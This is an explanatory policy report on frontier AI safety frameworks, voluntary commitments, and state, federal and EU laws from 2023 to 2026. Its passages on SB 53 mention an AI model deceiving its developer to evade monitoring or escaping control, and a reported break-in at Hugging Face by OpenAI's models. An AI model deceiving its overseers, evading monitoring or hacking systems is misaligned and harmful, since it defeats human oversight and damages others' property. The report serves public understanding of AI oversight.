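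- If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and its senior managers would consider deleting them.

ASL-3 security meant that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal the weights, and that even a state could not do so without significant expense. Before the model could be released, world-class experts also had to spend at least "many dozens of hours" on each type of threat, trying and failing to get seriously useful help from the model with its safeguards on.

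Anthropic's own staff ran this process and judged whether a warning was a false alarm. A designated officer reported to the board every quarter. The board had to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic had set up to help oversee the company. In the policy, Anthropic also said it could envisage loosening its restrictions substantially, in consultation with governments, if a reckless rival such as a rogue state seemed about to cause a global catastrophe.

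Anthropic later reworded the biological threshold as significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. This is roughly the help it judged its September 2026 model could give.

Under OpenAI's framework, staff rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and the ability to act autonomously. They rated it both without and with safeguards, and repeated the tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards on, and could continue developing it only if it rated high or lower. Limiting access to trusted users could count as a safeguard.

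OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate made the final decision, and the board could overrule it. The company's leaders appointed the Safety Advisory Group and could decide without its advice. OpenAI also promised independent audits of its test results, but left their timing to the advisory group, the leaders or the board.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* was looser. It set "Critical Capability Levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. A model would reach the lowest autonomy level if it could acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware. The framework paired these levels with "a spectrum of mitigation options", whereas Anthropic had fixed requirements. DeepMind planned to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute, compared with fourfold at Anthropic and twofold at OpenAI. One response was titled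 *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*.

### Scoring the White House promises

The White House had not assigned anyone to check whether the companies kept their commitments. On the first anniversary, a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the original seven signers what they had done, and six replied. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) was the first comprehensive check. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording, and scored all 16 signers on each. A company earned a point if they found evidence, published by the company by 31 December 2024, that it had done what the indicator described. They did not count press reports or leaks. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on about three-quarters,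 and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off date, came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and mostly passed by default |
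| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | The wording was too vague to judge firmly |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the White House's list |
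| Helping with society's problems | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The figure for model weights is uncertain. Wang and colleagues give 17% in their summary but 22.9% in their results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which they list among the companies that scored zero but give full marks in their detailed scores. Several signers also develop few models of their own and so have little to protect. Among the six largest developers in the study, the average works out at 44%, which is still poor for a promise to protect dangerous technology from theft.

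A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may still have kept it, since only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reason not to describe their defences in detail, but at least one disclosed enough to earn each of the three points on weight security, so the others could probably have said more without helping an attacker.

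A point can also mean less than it seems to. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum on safety standards just by belonging to a consortium run by the US safety institute. Meta's work with child-safety organisations earned it a point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores also do not show that signing changed what companies did. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other companies averaged 41%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. They scored only signatories, so they could not compare them with companies that had not signed, as King and Lenox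 did for Responsible Care.

Wang and colleagues recommend three changes to future commitments. Each promise should state its goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. Governments should fit promises to a company's role, so a firm that mostly uses other developers' models doesn't promise to protect weights it doesn't have. Companies should publish their progress in a form that outsiders can verify, for example in a report six months after signing. Anthropic already had a web page matching each of its promises to its actions. The researchers praise the format without endorsing everything Anthropic said it had done.

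### Counting the Seoul frameworks

The Seoul promise was easier to check because it had a deadline and required a public document. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the 16 original signers in February 2025. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise and gave six an F, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, divides the same results into six companies that complied fully, four that complied partly and six that fell short. Even among the companies that complied fully, the Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague and gave no grade above a B−.

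Four more companies later accepted the commitments, bringing the total to 20. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that twelve had published a framework by December 2025. Ten of those were among the original 16. The companies without a framework included Mistral, Inflection and Zhipu. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that IBM had only summarised its existing practices, while Samsung's document dealt with AI that runs on devices.

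Some of the published frameworks left out parts of what the Seoul text called for. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. By July 2026 the first four had weakened or dropped their promises to pause, according to expert reviewers quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

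This problem was foreseeable. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a forum post responding to the announcement, welcomed the promise as far more concrete than most. But it also complained that people gave companies credit for having a safety plan and paid almost no attention to what was in the plan or whether the company followed it.

### Was it reasonable to start with promises?

Voluntary promises could be made faster than laws. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), an analysis by the law firm DWT, pointed out that binding rules would take time to pass and that the commitments offered some accountability in the meantime. Promises could also apply across borders. The Seoul text covered developers in the United States, China, France, South Korea and the Gulf, which no single country's law could easily have done. Companies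 could also try different methods before anyone knew which worked.

The best argument against binding rules in 2023 and 2024 was that nobody knew enough to write good ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made it in retrospect in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He recalled that Anthropic thought AI might eventually help people make biological weapons or behave dangerously on its own, but did not know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Amodei has an obvious interest in how people judge that period, but his argument doesn't depend on his motives. Anthropic therefore favoured transparency. Developers would disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents, and lawmakers could use that evidence once the risks became clearer. Amodei now believes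 they are clear enough to justify binding rules.

OpenAI's changes to its own thresholds support him. In 2023, one of its two tests for a "Critical" cyber risk was whether a model could build working attacks on unknown flaws "across all software projects". By the time OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra, the wording had changed to "many" well-defended critical systems. A law that had copied the 2023 wording might not have covered Astra under that test. Flexibility let OpenAI correct the mistake, but it also let the company remove persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, and no outsider had to agree to either change.

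But uncertainty about where to set a threshold doesn't justify making disclosure optional. A company doesn't need a science of catastrophic risk to report whether it has a programme for catching insiders who steal model weights. By Amodei's reasoning, this period was supposed to produce information, yet Wang and colleagues could find published safety evaluations from only five of 16 companies. Governments could have required basic reports while leaving the thresholds to the developers. California and the EU later built on the companies' frameworks in roughly this way.

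The promises gave government testers their first access to leading models and led companies to write down dangers and responses that outsiders could then compare. Most of this required little sacrifice from the companies, however. OpenAI rated its o1-preview model "medium" in 2024, the highest rating at which its framework allowed a release, and Anthropic's models stayed at ASL-2 throughout the year. Neither company had yet reached the point where keeping its promises would mean stopping work on a model while its rivals continued.

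## 2024–2026: laws built on the companies' own frameworks

In 2024, while many companies were still writing their first safety frameworks, California's legislature passed a bill that would have made these frameworks compulsory and added duties well beyond them. The governor vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require the frameworks but leave out most of the other duties.

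### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write and follow a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. Developers would have needed a way to switch off the models they directly controlled, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen these rules.

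The bill split both the industry and the researchers. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists the Center for AI Safety and two pioneers of modern AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among the bill's backers. Elon Musk also supported it, and Anthropic, after winning changes, judged that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. OpenAI thought the federal government should handle the matter. The state chamber of commerce, CalChamber, argued that the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's position as the global hub of AI.

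In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Gavin Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. But he objected to the bill's design. Because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, he thought it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. It also applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting. He wanted rules based on more evidence about how AI was developing. Economic Security California Action, in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), replied for the bill's co-sponsors that he had forfeited the country's most promising chance of responsible guardrails.

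Newsom's objection about size is hard to reconcile with his signing of SB 53 exactly a year later. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and reserves most of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so it does even less about small developers. It mainly differs from the vetoed bill in having no ban on unreasonably risky releases, no compulsory off switch and no auditor. His objection about evidence is more consistent with his later actions, since he appointed a group of experts after the veto and lawmakers drew on its report when they wrote SB 53.

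### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In the text of the law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lawmakers acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish basic facts about it on release and report serious incidents. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also:

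- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year;
- publish, with each new or substantially changed model, summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, normally every three months.

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and the security of model weights. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

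Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Few incidents qualify. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is hurt. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Wiener told Pho that passing over the broader bill had been a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the break-in, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

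An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025), but lawmakers removed the requirement. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reported that they had weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

New York also narrowed its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. She complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed in March 2026, copies California's revenue threshold and drops the ban.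 It also cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, so a developer's first violation can now cost it $1 million and each later one $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

New York kept two stricter features. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That office may be the most important part of the law, because it lets a public body add detailed requirements without going back to the legislature.

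Illinois restored the audits in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The law made Illinois the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while trade groups warned about liability and the effect on open-source work, Particle News reported in *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*. The auditor checks whether the company complied, so an audit could find full compliance with a poor framework.

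| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | The same | The same | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above about 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
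| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 | No, but the regulator can evaluate models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties in January 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

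### The EU's law and its Code of Practice

One part of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) summarises the duties. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also address the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and damage to fundamental rights.

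Those duties are very general, so the Act provides for a Code of Practice to fill in the details. The European Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent experts, including Bengio, to chair the drafting. Nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and campaign groups commented on the drafts. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which some campaigners criticised as privileged access. The experts delivered the Code in July 2025, and the Commission and the member states then endorsed it. Independent experts therefore wrote much of this rulebook under a mandate from a public authority, whereas elsewhere they have mostly tested models against rules that developers wrote.

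The Code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that signs the safety chapter still writes its own framework and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it has to justify them and must not go ahead with a model that fails them. It must also assess four main dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, which had removed persuasion from the risks its own framework tracks, must therefore still assess manipulation for its models in Europe. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

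Signing the Code is voluntary and gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act. A company that refuses is still bound by the Act and has to show compliance another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed in the summer of 2025, while Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No leading Chinese developer was among the first signers.

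For a year the Commission could not enforce any of this. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and impose fines. It can also demand documents and order a company to correct a breach. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, added that anyone may file a complaint and that people who work with a provider can report a breach confidentially. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

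The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It probably cannot do much more at once. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) puts its model evaluation unit at 36 staff when the powers began. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

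### When a company lowers its own safeguard

All of these laws require a developer to have a safety framework and follow it, but they leave much of the content to the developer. This approach makes sense because it attaches a penalty to what used to be a voluntary commitment and makes lying about compliance illegal. The state also doesn't need its own laboratory or risk locking a bad threshold into law. But a developer with a strict framework has more ways to break the law than one with a lax framework, and in California a developer can escape a requirement in its framework by rewriting it.

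A hypothetical company has a new model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Its framework allows release only if the model's filters stop 95% of disguised test requests, but they stop 88%. Better filters would take six weeks to build, and a rival is launching within days. On 1 March the managers lower the requirement to 85%, and on 2 March they release the model.

SB 53 requires the company to publish a report on the model by 2 March, which can be part of the system card. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took to follow its framework. The company may black out trade secrets or details that would endanger the public, but it must explain in general terms what it removed and why. It has until 31 March to publish the changed framework with a justification, so the model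 could be in public use for 29 days before anyone outside the company learned that the requirement had been 95%.

A lawyer could argue that the published 95% rule binds the company until it publishes a new one, which would make the release a violation. The statute doesn't settle this. The company can avoid the argument by publishing everything on 2 March, after which the release is plainly lawful.

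Several people could still respond:

- **The attorney general** could sue if the company missed a deadline, gave no justification, misled the public or failed to follow even the new rule. Nobody else can seek the penalty.
- **Employees** responsible for managing the risk of such incidents could report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general or a federal authority, and the company could not lawfully punish them for it.
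- **The Office of Emergency Services** would receive the summaries about internal use, but it has no power over the release.
- **Customers, journalists and rivals** could read the justification and object.

Nobody could use SB 53 to reject the justification, restore the 95% rule or delay the launch. The company must give a justification, but the law sets no standard for judging it, so "our competitor was about to release" might be enough. A court might stop a release under another state law, but that would be a separate and much less certain case.

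Now suppose the managers had left the 95% rule in place and ignored it. That would be a clear violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest covered, takes in that much in less than a day. If the six-week delay would have cost $50 million and the attorney general catches 30% of such breaches, the penalty would have to exceed about $167 million to make waiting cheaper. Penalties for several violations might total several million dollars, which is still far too little. Publicity may deter a company more than the fine does.

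A dispute of this sort arose within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it rated "high" for cyber risk. The Midas Project, the watchdog that had graded the Seoul frameworks, accused OpenAI of omitting safeguards against model misbehaviour that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, which its tests suggested it could not. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI admitted its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of that ability. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

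The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Nolan that SB 53 set a very low floor: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the group made a second allegation in September, that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. Neither accusation proves a breach. But the February dispute shows that vague wording protects a company, because the company that writes an unclear rule is also the first to interpret it. An Illinois-style auditor would at least give a second opinion on such a question before a watchdog had to raise it.

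The invented company would have a harder time in Europe. If it had signed the Code, it would have to send the AI Office the changed framework, with an explanation, within five business days. More importantly, the duty to reduce serious risks comes from the Act, so the company could not lower the legal standard by lowering the requirement in its own document. The Commission could test the model, order stronger filters or have the model withdrawn. It could also fine the company more than the example's $167 million if the company's turnover were above about $5.6 billion. But the Commission would have to act after the launch, because a developer doesn't need its approval to release a model. It would also have to prove that 85% was not good enough, in a technical dispute with a company that knows the model better than anyone else.

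### The fight over preemption

The state laws have faced the threat of preemption from the start, meaning that a federal law or rule would override state laws on the same matter. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, with no federal safety rules to replace them. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Late in the year, Republican leaders tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

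President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "50 discordant" state ones, as quoted in DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC answered that neither the president nor the commission has that power.

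EPIC is right that a president can't repeal a state law by order, but lawsuits and threats to funding can still have an effect. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's law, which dealt mainly with discrimination by automated systems. The state replaced it with a milder one in May 2026, before any court had ruled. Colorado had already postponed the law once on its own, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive.

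The argument in Congress has moved from whether to block state laws to what the states would get in return. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft Great American AI Act that combined federal safety duties with three years of preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would leave existing laws such as California's in place. It also quoted a critic who said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but judged that as written it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

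Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, explains that the bill matches preemption to the functions the federal law takes on. In November Trahan went further and proposed "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

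The best argument for a single national rule is that a frontier model reaches every state on the same day. California's voters shouldn't decide alone how much risk Texans live with, or how long Texans wait for a useful product. Federal agencies also have classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that is needed to judge these models and that no state can match. Separate deadlines, forms and auditors for each state take up the time of the few people who understand the risks. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists uniformity among the sponsors' main reasons for the bill.

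The states can reply that they acted when Congress did not. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pointed to Congress's past gridlock on data protection and AI when he warned against giving it sole authority, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. States can also test policies without committing the whole country. Nobody yet knows whether yearly audits of AI developers work, and Illinois will produce some evidence. State laws on frontier safety are also more alike than the complaint about 50 discordant rules suggests. Three states have passed such laws, all with the same revenue threshold, and New York rewrote its own to resemble California's. Where they differ, a company can usually satisfy all three by following the strictest, for example by reporting every incident within 72 hours.

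Under SB 53, California's emergency office can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict. This would deal with much of the paperwork problem and still let a state demand more. The law also bars California's cities and counties from regulating catastrophic AI risk, so the state accepts the case for uniformity within its own borders.

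The case for preemption therefore depends on what Congress would put in place of the state rules. The 2025 ban would have removed them without replacing them. The case would be much stronger for a federal law with real testing and enforcement, at least on incident reports and on dangers that only federal agencies can assess. It is weaker for overriding state audit rules while auditing is still experimental. Floor preemption, which lets states keep more protective laws, would protect such experiments, but someone would have to decide which laws qualify, and companies would still face different rules in different states. No federal statute had settled these questions by the end of November 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws were due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

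## 2025 to early 2026: competition and the companies' commitments

The new state laws hold developers to safety frameworks that the developers can rewrite, so their reasons for rewriting them matter. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to weaken its safeguards if a rival behaved worse, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development even if rivals continued. In the weeks before OpenAI's change, people involved in its testing complained that it was rushed, and Google released a leading model without a safety report. Competition explains much of this, though not all of it as critics claim, because some of the rules that changed were also badly written.

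### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the company could release only models with a risk score of medium or lower after safeguards. On 15 April 2025, it replaced this rule with one that allowed the release of a model with High capability if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. This mostly changed how OpenAI scores risk, though *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported it as a loosening. Unlike the new score, the old one took safeguards into account, so a dangerous model with good enough safeguards could be released under either version.

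The real concession to rivalry is in a section on "marginal risk". If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. Before doing so, it must:

- rigorously confirm that the rival has done this;
- judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- announce the change publicly;
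- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reason was that a careless rival could raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. OpenAI shortened the clause to "we may adjust our requirements" in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and listed the conditions after it. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said in a LinkedIn message that the line foreshadowed a race to the bottom.

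The conditions are fairly strict as written, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Suppose a rival's filters stop 40% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 90%. OpenAI could drop to 45% and still be more protective than the rival, although it would have to argue that overall risk had barely risen. A rival's conduct can also influence a release without triggering the public announcement, because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether ordinary safeguards are good enough.

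### Shorter tests

Four days before OpenAI published the new framework, the Financial Times reported that the company had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with the process, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with the new o3 model, and that sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called the approach "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that automated tests had saved time.

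The contrast between six months and a few days probably overstates the decline. By 2025 OpenAI was improving its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so each release contained less that was new.

In 2023 OpenAI promised to test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector". These are copies of a model given extra training in a field such as biology, to show how much help a determined attacker could get from the model. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done such tests only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini mentioned a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but gave none for newer models.

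The 2025 framework then relaxed the requirement. It mentions fine-tuning for cases such as when OpenAI plans to release a model's weights. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was glad overall that it had updated the document. OpenAI's practice seems to have slipped before the company relaxed the rule.

A former OpenAI employee told the publication Obsolete that even inside the company it was hard to tell "what we had promised, if we had done it". When Obsolete asked about the shortened tests, a spokesperson referred it to the updated framework.

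### Late and missing safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 without a model card, its name for a system card. The company said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that this almost certainly brought the model under the White House commitment to publish safety reports on models more powerful than any then available. A spokesperson said on 2 April that a report was "forthcoming", and Google published a six-page card on 16 April, about three weeks after the launch.

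Google said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it would publish a detailed technical report "once per model family's release", after the whole 2.5 series became generally available. A longer report seems to have appeared in late June. Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate".

The disagreement was about what counts as a release. Google treated the March version as a preview, even though the public could already use it. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Google answered that it was keeping its promises and that UK AISI had tested Gemini 2.5, which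 it had declined to confirm in April. The lawmakers' definition is better because a safety report is supposed to tell people about a model's dangers while they are using it, and an attacker can misuse a preview as easily as a finished product.

Other companies also had gaps in their safety reporting. OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research tool weeks after the launch. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. That was a fair reading of the White House text, which did not cover models less capable than the leading one. Meta's card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's.

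Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first had grown and that safety standards were falling across the industry. But Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* contrasted Google with Anthropic, OpenAI and "even Meta", which had published system cards. Rivalry may have made Google hurry, but those companies faced the same competition, so it can't be the whole reason that Google alone launched its flagship without a card.

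### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's change matters more than the others because its policy was the model for the rest and the promise it changed was the most demanding. The original Responsible Scaling Policy said its safety levels required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the passage. Anthropic also described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

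Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which at first covered only an extreme emergency. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version of the policy, which took effect in October 2024. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another frontier developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

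Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept its existing ASL-3 protections, including those against amateurs making chemical or biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights became a recommendation.

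Anthropic added two documents. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that the company grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, cover all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and must explain why the benefits justify the danger. If Anthropic's main argument for going ahead is that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report.

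An appendix still includes a narrower promise to delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined for now as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

| Anthropic's position | What it promised in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead over every rival | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
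| All close rivals have strong safeguards | To delay until its own are at least as good |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's two promises to delay no longer bind it if even one competitor is careless. Theorists had long expected rivalry to do the most damage in that situation.

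#### The argument for the change

Anthropic argued that if a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not happened yet. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

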